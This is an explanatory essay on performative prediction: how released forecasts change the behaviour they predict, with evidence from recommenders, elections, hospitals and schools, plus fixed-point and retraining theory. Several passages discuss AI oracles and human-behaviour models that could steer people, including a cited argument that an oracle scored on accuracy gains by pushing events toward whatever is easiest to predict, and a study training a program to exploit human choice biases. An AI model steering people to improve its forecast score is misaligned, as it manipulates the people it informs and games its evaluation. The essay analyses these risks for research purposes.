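# Performative prediction and the limits of human models used only to predict

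## Human models that only predict, and how their forecasts reach people

Performative prediction is prediction in which the deployed model changes the data it predicts. If a widely trusted service forecasts that share prices will rise, investors buy and push prices up. Machine learning researchers have used this name since 2020, when Perdomo and colleagues introduced it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), explains that the word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it refers to statements such as "I promise", which perform an act instead of describing something.

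Machines can now learn to predict human behaviour in some detail, and anyone who can predict behaviour in detail may be able to steer it. Performative prediction therefore matters for a proposal in AI safety to let such machines forecast what people will do but never choose actions. Whether this restriction prevents steering depends on whether and how receiving a forecast changes people's behaviour.

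Economists, sociologists and philosophers argued about how predictions affect what they predict long before machine learning. The economist Oskar Morgenstern claimed in 1928 that public reactions make correct economic forecasting impossible. Robert Merton named the "self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1948 essay; his best-known example is a sound bank that fails because depositors hear it is failing and withdraw their money. Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the king whose father brought a prophecy about by trying to escape it. Popper's term also covers self-defeating predictions. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) places current work on AI forecasting in this tradition, along with the 1954 replies to Morgenstern by Grunberg and Modigliani and by Simon. They used a fixed-point theorem to show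 that a public forecast can allow for its own effect and still come true.

### Predicting mistakes, and using them

A human model is a learned model that predicts what people will choose, say or do, including their mistakes. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe a recent one, Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model made by Meta, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. The training loss counted only the human responses, so training adjusted the model only to match what people did.

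They then tested Centaur on participants whose data they had kept out of training. It beat the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks in all but one experiment. They measured performance by negative log-likelihood, which falls as a model puts more probability on the choice the person made. Centaur averaged 0.44 and the specialised models 0.56. If those are natural logarithms, they correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.64 and 0.57 on the actual choice, which is a clear gain but still far from perfect prediction.

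Centaur's predictive skill is also specific to people. In a set of economic games, it predicted human responses with 64% accuracy, but only 35% for an artificial agent with matched statistics. When Binz and colleagues let it play a decision task by itself, it showed the same range of strategies as the human players. In some runs it planned ahead, in others it repeated whatever had been rewarded before, and in others it did some of both. A model that assumed people always choose sensibly would miss that range.

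A record of where people go wrong can also be used to exploit them. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) showed how in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. Their players repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, and saw a smiley face whenever the choice earned a reward. The researchers first trained a neural network on the games of 484 people to predict each next choice. Then they froze that network and trained a second program against it. The second program decided before every turn which squares would earn a reward, and was itself rewarded each time the simulated player picked a target square.

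The rules made it assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it learned to steer players toward the target by timing the rewards. It placed the target's rewards on turns when the player was likely to pick the target, and the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to pick that square. The 157 new human players chose the target 70% of the time, where equal rewards would suggest 50%. Simulated players had chosen it 76% of the time.

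In the study by CSIRO, the Australian science agency, one network learned people's habits and only predicted their behaviour, while a separate program with a separate reward did the steering. CSIRO's news release (2021) described the two as a single machine that learned about the players and then targeted their vulnerabilities. Dezfouli and his co-authors also used the design for a benign purpose, training an "adversary" to produce a fair split between players in a game of social exchange. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports both benign and hostile uses in decision support. Its researchers modelled how people respond to an AI system's explanations and then altered the explanations to suit a goal. People working with the AI made better decisions in most tasks when the goal was benign, but using the same behaviour models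 for a hostile goal made their decisions markedly less fair to a protected group.

One possible remedy is to restrict human models to prediction-only use. This means using a model to forecast what people will do or to infer what they wanted from what they did, but never to search for actions that bring about a chosen human response. For instance, if a model predicts that hurried shoppers grab whatever is at eye level, then a hurried purchase is weak evidence of what the shopper likes.

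The same hope applies to more general systems. Rubi and Johannes, in a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI-safety research, use "oracle" to mean an AI system that answers questions and takes no other action. Heitzig describes the reasoning behind such designs, including the current Scientist AI programme: a system that only reports what it believes should have no way to acquire a drive to reshape the world. But the ban covers only search, not what happens after the system gives its forecast.

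### AI forecasts now have readers

That gap matters because people have reason to act on a machine's forecasts. In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One question was whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres, so the entrants were partly predicting what officials would decide. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours on his bot.

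This result is limited because the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and the contest looks only four months ahead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a harder test, in which a team of ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. That margin is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), and it is down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. Overall, bots and human forecasters seem roughly equal on short-range questions.

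AI forecasts attract customers because they match those of human experts at a lower price. A forecast from human experts can take a week and cost more than $10,000, according to the Hindustan Times, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the rival firm Mantic, says that clients already use its forecasts when they trade, and that the effect on markets is probably small so far. Shevlane is describing his own product, but The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* also lists the British government among the organisations Mantic has worked for.

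*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a commentary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that nobody has yet shown that AI systems have the same skill on conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them. The question "How likely is she to finish if we tell her 80%?" is both conditional and causal. A system that is good at forecasting other events could therefore still be bad at predicting its own effect on the world.

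### Four routes from forecast to person

The simplest way for a forecast to reach people is for them to read it. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of drivers leaving a concert. An accident partly blocks the main road, and a navigation service forecasts that a small cross-country road will be faster. So many drivers read the forecast and take the small road that it jams. The drivers act on the service's estimate without any persuasion or deceit.

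A forecast can also affect a person who may never see it, when someone with power over them acts on it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) discusses models that estimate a hospital patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment and move to supportive care. The patient then dies, and the forecast appears correct in the hospital's records.

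Sometimes a forecast feeds directly into a price, a ranking or a default setting, without anyone making a new decision about the person. In lending, the standard example, a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, and the bank's pricing turns that rating into a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, which can cause the predicted default. The applicant sees the rate but may not know that a forecast raised it.

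Finally, a forecast about one person can later affect others whom the model never assessed, by changing the data used to train the next model. Suppose a hospital forecasts that a patient will probably be back within weeks, a nurse follows up, and the patient stays well. The hospital's data now contain a high-risk patient who did not return. Fybish and Susnjak use this case to show how a prediction can make itself false and change the relation between patients' features and their outcomes. Retraining on many such records can lead the next model to rate similar patients as low-risk, unless the data also record who received the follow-up. The hospital may then stop following up with the kind of patients it had been helping.

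Hiding a forecast from its subject therefore closes only the first of these routes, and perhaps not completely, because people can respond to a model's existence without seeing its forecasts. A patient who knows that "high-risk" cases get extra care has a reason to exaggerate symptoms. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention families who buy books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict students' success.

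### Influence, incentive, inaccuracy and agency

When people say that a forecast "manipulates" its audience, they tend to conflate four things. Influence is the difference between what people do when a forecast is released and what they would do if none were. An incentive to influence is a reward or training signal that favours forecasts because of their effect on the outcome. Inaccuracy after release is the gap between the forecast and the true probability once people have reacted. Agency here means selecting outputs because of what they will cause.

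Each can occur without the other three, as some invented cases show. In one, a village newsletter reprints an old table that lists the bakery as selling out by noon on Saturdays. Without the reprint, the bread would now last until three, but readers come early and it is gone by noon. The table influenced the outcome, but it was accurate, it earned nobody a reward, and a table cannot select anything.

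Suppose a firm sends students their odds of finishing, under a contract that pays it a bonus for each student who finishes. More optimistic letters would raise the finishing rate, so the contract gives the firm an incentive to influence students. But the firm's formula is older than the contract, and nobody has retuned it. One student's letter gives the same odds she had already worked out for herself, so she carries on as before and the odds are accurate.

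A forecast can be wrong without anyone reacting to it. A model trained before the course added a final exam will overestimate students' chances even if they delete its messages unread, because the forecast was already wrong before it was released.

A hypothetical example of agency alone is a program that searches possible messages for the one most likely to keep a student enrolled. Its operators are testing it without sending the messages and give it no reward for results, so every message does equally well. The program breaks the tie by printing its best estimate, which happens to be correct. An inspector who checked only the accuracy of the forecasts would find nothing wrong.

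Real cases mix the four. The navigation forecast was influential but inaccurate, and drivers could see the mistake from their cars. The mortality forecast was both influential and accurate, which is worse for oversight because people usually check a forecaster by whether the forecasts come true.

Researchers also disagree about which of the four is the problem. Rubi and Johannes worry most about the incentive. In their example, a trusted oracle can forecast either a rise or a fall in the stock market and be right either way, and an oracle graded on accuracy gains by pushing events towards whatever is easiest to predict. Heitzig accepts influence, because people consult a forecaster in order to be influenced by the answer. He wants to remove the discretion to pick among several answers that would each come true. Some institutions want their forecasts to influence events. Kehrenberg and colleagues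 describe American school districts that forecast which pupils may fail to graduate so that schools can help them and prove the forecast wrong. A safeguard against one of the four can succeed completely without changing the others.

### A student, a forecast and a score

A small invented example makes it possible to compute what each safeguard does. An online course platform forecasts the probability p that a student will finish. If the platform tells her nothing, she finishes with probability 0.70. If it tells her p, she finishes with probability

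r(p) = 0.6 + 0.2p.

The reaction function r gives the true probability of the outcome once the forecast p is released. This student's chance of finishing rises slightly with the forecast, in a straight line from 0.6 at a forecast of 0 to 0.8 at a forecast of 1. The platform's influence on her is r(p) − 0.70, and its error after release is the distance between p and r(p). Both depend on p, which the platform picks. A real platform would have to estimate r, and real students would not all respond along the same straight line.

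What the platform should tell her depends partly on how someone grades its forecasts. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is in. The Brier score, the usual example, is the squared error (y − p)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. For an event with true probability q, a forecast of p has the expected score

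q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term on the right contains p, and it is smallest when p equals q. A forecaster who wants the best expected score should therefore report the honest probability. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. If the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.24. Exaggerating the forecast to 0.8 worsens the expected score by 0.04, to 0.28.

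The argument requires q to stay fixed as p varies. Rain meets this condition because forecasts don't change the weather. For the student, q is r(p), so changing the forecast also changes the second term, q(1 − q), which measures how uncertain it is whether she will finish.

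## How much released predictions change the people they describe

The student's reaction function has a slope of 0.2, so her chance of finishing rises by two percentage points when the platform raises its forecast by ten. The 0.2 is invented, but researchers can estimate real slopes. A slope of 0 means that the forecast has no effect on the outcome, as with a rain forecast. At a slope of 1, the chance of the outcome rises by as much as the forecast does. A negative slope means that a higher forecast makes the outcome less likely, as when a hospital warning sends a nurse to check on the patient.

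Measuring the slope is harder than measuring accuracy because competent forecasters give high forecasts to students who would have finished anyway. Forecasts and outcomes therefore rise together even if no student reads a forecast. To separate a forecast's effect from its accuracy, researchers have to change the forecast while keeping everything else about the person the same. The cleanest studies do this by showing people randomly chosen false predictions.

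### Predictions of people's own tastes

Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, often show users a prediction of how many stars they will give an item. Users then rate the item on the same scale, so the slope is easy to interpret as the number of stars the rating changes for each one-star change in the prediction shown.

Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, asked people to rate films they had already rated. When people saw no prediction, they mostly repeated their earlier rating. When the researchers showed them a "prediction" one point above or below that rating, the new ratings shifted in the same direction. However, people were rating the films from memory and may have taken the number as a hint about what they once thought.

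In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem by collecting ratings straight after a first viewing. In their first experiment, 206 people watched an episode of a little-known sitcom and saw an invented prediction of either 1.5 or 4.5 stars out of five. In the second, a working recommender chose an unfamiliar show for each of 197 people, and the researchers displayed its prediction either unchanged or shifted by 1.5 stars. In the third, 61 people each rated 40 jokes, with predictions up to 1.5 stars too high or too low. Dividing the gap in average ratings by the gap in predictions gives the slope.

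| What people rated | Gap in prediction (stars) | Gap in average rating (stars) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitcom, prediction shown before viewing | 3 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Sitcom, prediction shown after viewing | 3 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Sitcom, prediction from a system described as an early test version | 3 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Various shows, real recommender | 3 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Jokes, real recommender | 3 | 1.06 | 0.35 |

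For the jokes, the average response was close to a straight line across the whole range, like the student's. The correlation between the shift in the prediction and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 across individuals, so a few people moved away from what the system predicted.

The second experiment also shows why slope and influence need separate names. People who saw the recommender's unaltered prediction rated the show an average of 0.13 stars above that prediction, and people who saw no prediction rated it an average of 0.14 stars above the same prediction. The unaltered prediction therefore had no detectable influence, although the slope was 0.17. The slope measures how much ratings would change if the forecaster changed the number, so it may be steep even when the forecasts released so far have not affected anyone's rating.

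These effects also distort the recommender's own records. At a slope of 0.35, a prediction that is one star too high raises the user's rating by about 0.35 stars. The operator then records an error of about 0.65 stars instead of 1, so the system seems more accurate than it is. The shifted rating also goes into the data for the next round of predictions.

The main weakness of this evidence is that it measures only the ratings people typed. Predictions shown after the episode shifted ratings about as much as predictions shown before it, when they could still have affected how people experienced it. This suggests that the predictions changed people's answers more than their enjoyment, and the experiments did not test whether anyone went on to watch more of the show. The effect also depends on how the prediction is presented. *Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game*, from Emory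 Business, describes further experiments by Bockstedt and his co-authors in which a score out of five biased people more than a pointer on a scale from "hate it" to "love it" did.

### A prediction that stays hidden

People can also react to a prediction without knowing what it is. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four experiments in which 1,305 people were offered a choice. Two of the experiments used the same one-off game, played for real money. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the person would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were fixed before people chose, so taking both boxes paid $1 more whatever the AI had predicted. Nobody learned the prediction until after they had chosen. The game is a version of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher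 Robert Nozick published in 1969 and decision theorists still dispute.

The researchers had fixed the answer in advance, so no AI predicted anything. But 41% of people in the first experiment still gave up the sure dollar, compared with 26% when a random wheel had supposedly filled Box B. In the second experiment, with 601 people, the shares were 42–45% and 15%. Across both experiments, mentioning an AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. Some participants first talked with a chatbot instructed to make them feel understood and predicted, but this made no difference.

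Trust in the AI's accuracy does not seem to explain why people left the dollar. Suppose someone thinks the prediction will match whatever they choose with probability q. By that reasoning, taking only Box B is worth 3q dollars on average and taking both is worth 1 + 3(1 − q), so leaving the dollar pays only if q is above two-thirds. Participants put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, just below that threshold, and people who left the dollar held much the same beliefs about accuracy as people who took it.

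Naito and Shirado conclude that the two groups differed in whether they treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted. Some written explanations suggest confusion, even though everyone had to pass a comprehension check first. A few people who took only Box B said they had expected the AI to predict caution and had done the opposite, but a prediction of caution would have left Box B empty.

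These two experiments don't provide a slope, because they varied whether a prediction existed and kept its content hidden. They also show a gap in the definition of influence, because a forecast can change behaviour before it is released.

A later experiment with 201 people did vary the content of the prediction. They played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each one. For half of them it was always "only Box B", and for the other half it was always "both". In the last round, 30.6% of those who saw "both" took only Box B, compared with about 49% of those who saw "only Box B", a figure inferred from the overall hit rate. If the two predictions are treated as forecasts that 0% and 100% of people would take only Box B, the slope of the actual share against the forecast was roughly 0.18. The AI's hit rate rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds, although its predictions never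 changed.

Naito and Shirado describe this as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy, but money is at least part of the explanation. When the AI always predicted "both", Box B was always empty, so anyone who took only Box B earned nothing that round and had a good reason to switch to taking both. This is closer to a bank turning a risk score into an interest rate than to a person believing what a machine says about them.

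### Election forecasts

A rating concerns one person, but a public forecast reaches millions at once and describes what they will do together. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, studied forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning. They start from a standard model in which a person votes if

P × B + D > C,

where P is the perceived chance of casting the deciding vote, B the benefit if the preferred side wins, D the sense of duty and C the cost of voting. A forecast that makes the result look settled lowers P.

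An election looks more settled to readers when a forecast reports the chance of winning instead of the expected vote share. Suppose a forecast gives a candidate 52% of the vote in a two-candidate race, with a standard error of two points. If errors follow a bell curve, her chance of winning is 84%. The two figures convey nearly the same information.

In a survey experiment with 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center panel, people shown a candidate's chance of winning were more certain that the leader would win than people shown the expected vote share. About one in ten mistook the probability for a vote share. In a later game that simulated elections, participants voted less often as the forecast chance of winning moved away from 50:50, while projected vote shares had no detectable effect. The game isolates the effect of the forecast well, but it cannot reproduce the sense of duty, voting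 habits and polling-station queues that affect turnout in real elections.

Field evidence points the same way, but the effects vary widely in size. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. In the United States, studies of television networks calling a race before western states had finished voting mostly found small effects. Turnout rose when campaigners telephoned people to say a race was close, but similar messages on postcards had no effect, possibly because people never read them.

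The forecast predicts who wins rather than turnout, and its effect on who wins depends on how close the race is. Imagine 100 voters who split 52 to 48. If 3% of the leader's supporters think she is safe and stay at home, she still wins by about 50 to 48. If the split is 51 to 49 and 5% stay at home, she loses. A forecast can therefore change many people's behaviour without changing the winner, or change a few people's and reverse the result. A reversal needs an overconfident forecast in a close race, since a well-calibrated one would stay near 50:50 and give nobody a reason to stay at home.

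Many forecasters put Hillary Clinton's chances above 90% in 2016, and she lost. It is unknown whether the forecasts contributed to her loss. In *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper*, a post on R-bloggers, the three researchers accept that their work cannot settle whether forecasts were decisive.

An accident two years later came closer to a natural experiment. On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives, which the Democrats went on to win. The betting market PredictIt moved above 50% for the Republicans, and yields on American government bonds rose by two to four hundredths of a percentage point. Financial experts blamed the forecast because little else was happening at that hour. The evidence is from a single evening with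 no comparison group, but the error came from the model's handling of the counts, not from any real change in the Republicans' chances.

### Forecasts that doctors and teachers act on

The most serious examples of self-fulfilling forecasts come from medicine, and the best-known work on them is mostly theoretical. Fybish and Susnjak use the mortality model that leads doctors to withdraw treatment as an illustration and do not measure its effect. *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science* (2022), by De-Arteaga and Elmer, reviews how such forecasts can arise in emergency care. Neither work estimates how many patients died because of a forecast.

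Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally, in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), that a model can harm patients and still rank them correctly by risk after deployment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of one group of patients and 50% of another survive with treatment. A model correctly rates the second group as higher risk, doctors stop treating that group, and its survival falls to 30%. The model still ranks the groups correctly, and the gap between them is now wider. A hospital that checked only the ranking would conclude that the model was working well.

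The slope in such cases could be very steep, but it is hard to measure for the same reason. If doctors withdraw treatment from every patient with a bleak forecast, nobody sees how those patients would have fared if treatment had continued. Researchers gave out false predictions about jokes at random, but no ethics board would let them do that with forecasts of death.

The effects can be measured better in schools, where they look smaller. Wisconsin scores pupils on their risk of dropping out and passes the results to their schools. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated nearly a decade of data from this system. It compared pupils just on either side of the cut-offs for the risk labels, who should differ only in the label. The system ranked pupils accurately. It may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit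 percentage, but the data could not rule out that it had no effect.

A result near zero has at least two explanations. Schools may have ignored the warnings, or they may have acted on them but had nothing to offer that helped. In the first case, a school that started paying attention could produce a much larger effect with the same forecasts. The comparison also covers only pupils near a cut-off, so it provides little evidence about those with extreme scores.

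The oldest dispute about the size of these effects also comes from schools. For *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), Rosenthal and Jacobson told teachers at a Californian primary school that a test had identified pupils who were about to bloom. They had actually picked about a fifth of the pupils at random. A year later the "bloomers" had gained about 12 IQ points and the other pupils about 8. That 4-point difference is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, and almost all of it came from the two youngest year groups. The psychologist Robert Thorndike objected that the IQ test was unreliable for children that young.

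Later experiments mostly found smaller effects. Stephen Raudenbush combined 18 of them in 1984 and found an average effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect was close to zero where teachers had already known their pupils for more than about two weeks. In *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2005), a review of the whole literature, Jussim and Harber concluded that self-fulfilling prophecies do occur in classrooms but usually have small effects, and that teachers' expectations match pupils' later results mainly because teachers judge them accurately. They left open the possibility of larger effects on pupils from stigmatised groups.

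A forecast can come true without having influenced the outcome. A teacher who correctly expects a pupil to do badly may have caused the failure, or may simply know the pupil. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only with a study that changes the teacher's expectation.

### Performative power

The slope describes a small change in one forecast. A regulator may care more about how far a company could move people if it tried. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure of this in *Performative Power* (2022). Let z(u) be the behaviour of person u under the company's present algorithm, and z_f(u) the behaviour of the same person if the company switched to algorithm f. Performative power is then

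P = max over f of the average over all u of E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)].

It is the largest average change in behaviour that the company could produce with the algorithms available to it. The company doesn't have to want the change or ever make it.

For a straight-line reaction function, power is the slope multiplied by the furthest distance the forecaster can move the forecast. If the course platform now tells the student 0.7, it could lower her chance of finishing by 0.14 by telling her 0 instead, or raise it by 0.06 by telling her 1, so its power over her is the larger figure, 0.14. A rule that kept the platform's forecasts within 0.1 of the present one would cut that power to 0.02 without changing how responsive she is.

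Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured how much the order of online search results affects what people click in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2024). Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results before they appeared on the screen. Because the rearrangement was random, differences in clicks showed the effect of the order itself. Across tens of thousands of clicks, a result lost a substantial share of its clicks when the extension moved it down the page.

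A search ranking is partly a prediction of what the user will find useful, so the experiment measures how a deployed prediction changes behaviour. But it measures only the ranking's total effect. People may click on the top result because they trust the search engine's judgement or because it is the nearest one, and the experiment cannot separate the two. People who volunteer to install a research extension may also search differently from everyone else.

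### What makes the slope steep or shallow

Trust in the source has the most direct experimental support. When Adomavicius and colleagues described their recommender as a tentative, early version, the slope fell from 0.23 to 0.08 and was no longer distinguishable from zero, so people were not just drifting towards whatever number they had just seen. This kind of trust is different from liking AI. Naito and Shirado found no link between people's attitudes to AI and their choice of boxes, and people who knew more about AI were more likely to leave the dollar behind. In hypothetical versions of the game, such as a job search in which an employer had predicted whether the applicant would interview elsewhere, 27% went along with an AI's prediction and 37% with a human expert's, compared with 11% who made the same choice when there was no predictor. If people's trust depends on how well forecasters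 perform, forecasters will gain influence as they become more accurate.

The number of people who see a prediction matters most when the outcome depends on what many of them do. One driver who follows a navigation forecast has almost no effect on traffic, but ten thousand can block a road. Voters who respond to a forecast can similarly decide a close race together. Experiments on individuals cannot detect this effect because each participant's choice leaves everyone else's situation unchanged. Multiplying the effect on one person by the size of the audience doesn't give the total effect either, because people also react to each other.

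The slope is probably lower when acting on a prediction takes more effort or money. Rating a joke half a star higher takes no extra effort, and jokes produced the steepest slope in the table. Keeping a pupil in school takes money and years of work by other people, and the Wisconsin warnings had at most a small effect. These studies differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive. When a forecast makes inaction easier, as when supporters read that their candidate is safe, the effort of acting has the opposite effect.

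The last condition is whether readers have their own evidence to check the forecast against. Teachers who had known their pupils for a few weeks were hard to mislead. Cosley and colleagues found that users could detect a recommender that manipulated its predictions, though it still shifted their ratings. FiveThirtyEight corrected its error the same evening because real results kept coming in. A doctor who withdraws treatment after a forecast of death gets no later results that could correct the forecast.

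## Forecasts that stay true once released, and models that stay fitted to the data they create

When the platform tells the student 0.70, her chance of finishing becomes 0.74, so releasing the forecast makes it wrong. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani replied to Morgenstern that a forecaster can avoid this by allowing for the forecast's own effect. They made the argument for market prices, and Herbert Simon made it for election polls in his own reply that year.

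Grunberg and Modigliani imagined a public forecast P of a commodity's price. Suppliers base their expectations partly on P, so the resulting price is a function of P, written R(P). Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains that a correct public forecast, with R(P) = P, exists whenever R is continuous (a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the price) and bounded (the price stays within fixed limits). Both 1954 papers relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology.

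For a single probability the proof takes only a few lines. Let r be any continuous reaction function on the interval from 0 to 1, and let

g(p) = r(p) − p

be the amount by which the true probability exceeds the forecast. At a forecast of 0, g equals r(0), which cannot be negative because it is a probability. At a forecast of 1, g equals r(1) − 1, which cannot be positive. Since g has no jumps, it must equal zero somewhere between the two ends, and there r(p) = p. On a graph, the curve of r runs from the left side of a square to the right side, so it has to meet the diagonal.

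A forecast p is self-consistent, or a fixed point, when r(p) = p. For the student, solving 0.6 + 0.2p = p gives p = 0.75. If the platform tells her 0.75, her probability of finishing is 0.75.

The proof shows that a fixed point exists but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera objects that the forecaster would have to know the whole of R, including how far people will believe the forecast. If the student only half trusts the platform, so that each forecast moves her half as far from 0.70 as before, her reaction function becomes 0.65 + 0.1p and the fixed point falls to about 0.72. The correct forecast therefore depends on the level of trust, and a forecaster who misjudges that level will get the forecast wrong.

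Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a general model of exchange under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. For some economies, then, Grunberg and Modigliani were too optimistic in concluding that the main difficulties of predicting society are those of private prediction, meaning forecasts that nobody else hears.

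### Reaching a fixed point without looking for it

A forecaster can reach a fixed point without knowing the reaction function. Suppose the platform finds that 70% of students like this one finish when given no forecast, so it tells the next class 0.70, and 74% of that class finish. An analyst sees that the forecast was too low and raises it to 0.74, and 74.8% of the following class finish. The next forecast is 0.748, and the one after that is 0.7496.

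After each round, the forecast is a fifth as far from 0.75 as it was before, because the slope of the reaction function is 0.2. The analyst has no target in mind and may not know that students react to the forecasts, but correcting last term's error each time is enough to make the forecast converge to 0.75.

For a straight-line reaction, each round multiplies the forecast's distance from the fixed point by the slope, so this process fails when the slope is too steep. At a slope of −0.5, the forecasts overshoot the fixed point by less each round. At −1 they swing back and forth forever, and at steeper slopes they move further away. The slopes measured for ratings in the last section ranged from 0.08 to 0.35, so forecasts of that kind should settle within a few rounds.

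Low slopes also make it unlikely that a continuous reaction has more than one fixed point. If a and b are both fixed points, raising the forecast from a to b raises the outcome by b − a, so the average slope between them is 1. The slopes measured in the rating experiments were all well below 1. But those experiments measured averages over many people and wide gaps, so they could have missed a narrow range in which some people react sharply.

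### Reactions with a threshold

People often act on a forecast only when it crosses a cut-off. Suppose a counsellor phones every student whose forecast is below 0.5. Students who get the call finish with probability 0.9, and students who don't get it finish with probability 0.2:

r(p) = 0.9 if p < 0.5, and r(p) = 0.2 if p ≥ 0.5.

This reaction has no fixed point. A forecast below 0.5 is too low because it prompts a call that raises the student's chance to 0.9, while a forecast of 0.5 or more is too high because nobody calls and the chance is only 0.2. If the platform keeps updating its forecast to match the last result, it will alternate between 0.9 and 0.2 and be badly wrong every time. The existence proof fails here because the curve jumps from above the diagonal to below it at 0.5 without crossing it.

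The jump disappears if the college has many counsellors whose cut-offs are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. The average reaction then falls steadily between those two values and crosses the diagonal at about 0.51, so a forecast of about 0.51 is accurate, with about 44% of the students getting a call. But the slope there is −3.5, so a platform that learns only by correcting its last error will never settle on that forecast. Its forecasts move away from 0.51 and return to alternating between 0.9 and 0.2.

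If the student gives up when her odds look worse than even, the reaction runs the other way:

r(p) = 0.2 if p < 0.5, and r(p) = 0.9 if p ≥ 0.5.

Now 0.2 and 0.9 are both fixed points, so the platform can tell her either one and be right. If it starts with 0.49 and corrects itself, it moves to 0.2 and stays there. If it starts with 0.50, it moves to 0.9. A difference of one percentage point in the first forecast, which could be just noise in the data, decides whether she will probably finish. The platform's records look equally good afterwards in both cases. A later section covers rules for choosing between such answers.

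Palacio-Vera connects these patterns to two kinds of people in a crowd. His "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. His "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors who run to the bank because they expect a run. A crowd of hermits produces a falling reaction, which can meet the diagonal only once, while a crowd of trackers produces a rising one, which can meet it several times.

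In his model, a crowd of trackers who fully believe the forecaster can make a public forecast correct even when nobody could have made a correct private one. Before the announcement, the depositors' behaviour depends on their guesses about each other, so an outsider has no definite outcome to predict. The announcement settles those guesses. The forecast is then correct because everyone listened, so its accuracy doesn't show that the forecaster understood the bank.

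### Models that produce their own data

A deployed system usually applies a learned rule to thousands of people, collects the results and trains the next version on them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), a revised version of the 2020 paper that named the field, extended the idea of a fixed point from single forecasts to models retrained in this way.

Let θ be the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Let z = (x, y) be one record, with a person's features x and outcome y, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss on that record. Performative prediction adds a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of records that people would generate if model θ were in use. A bank that switched from one credit model to another would then collect different records, even from the same applicants.

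The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the records that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

θ appears twice in this formula because changing the model changes both its predictions and the data used to test them. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D is the same for every θ, so only the predictions change.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself:

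θ_S minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ_S).

Here the data stay fixed while θ varies. An engineer can check stability by deploying the model, collecting new records and retraining on them. If the model is stable, retraining returns the same parameters.

For a single forecast with squared error as the loss, a forecast p is stable when r(p) = p, which is the fixed-point condition again. This is because the forecast that best fits a class's records is the share who finished, such as 0.74 if 74% did, so retraining after a forecast of p always gives r(p).

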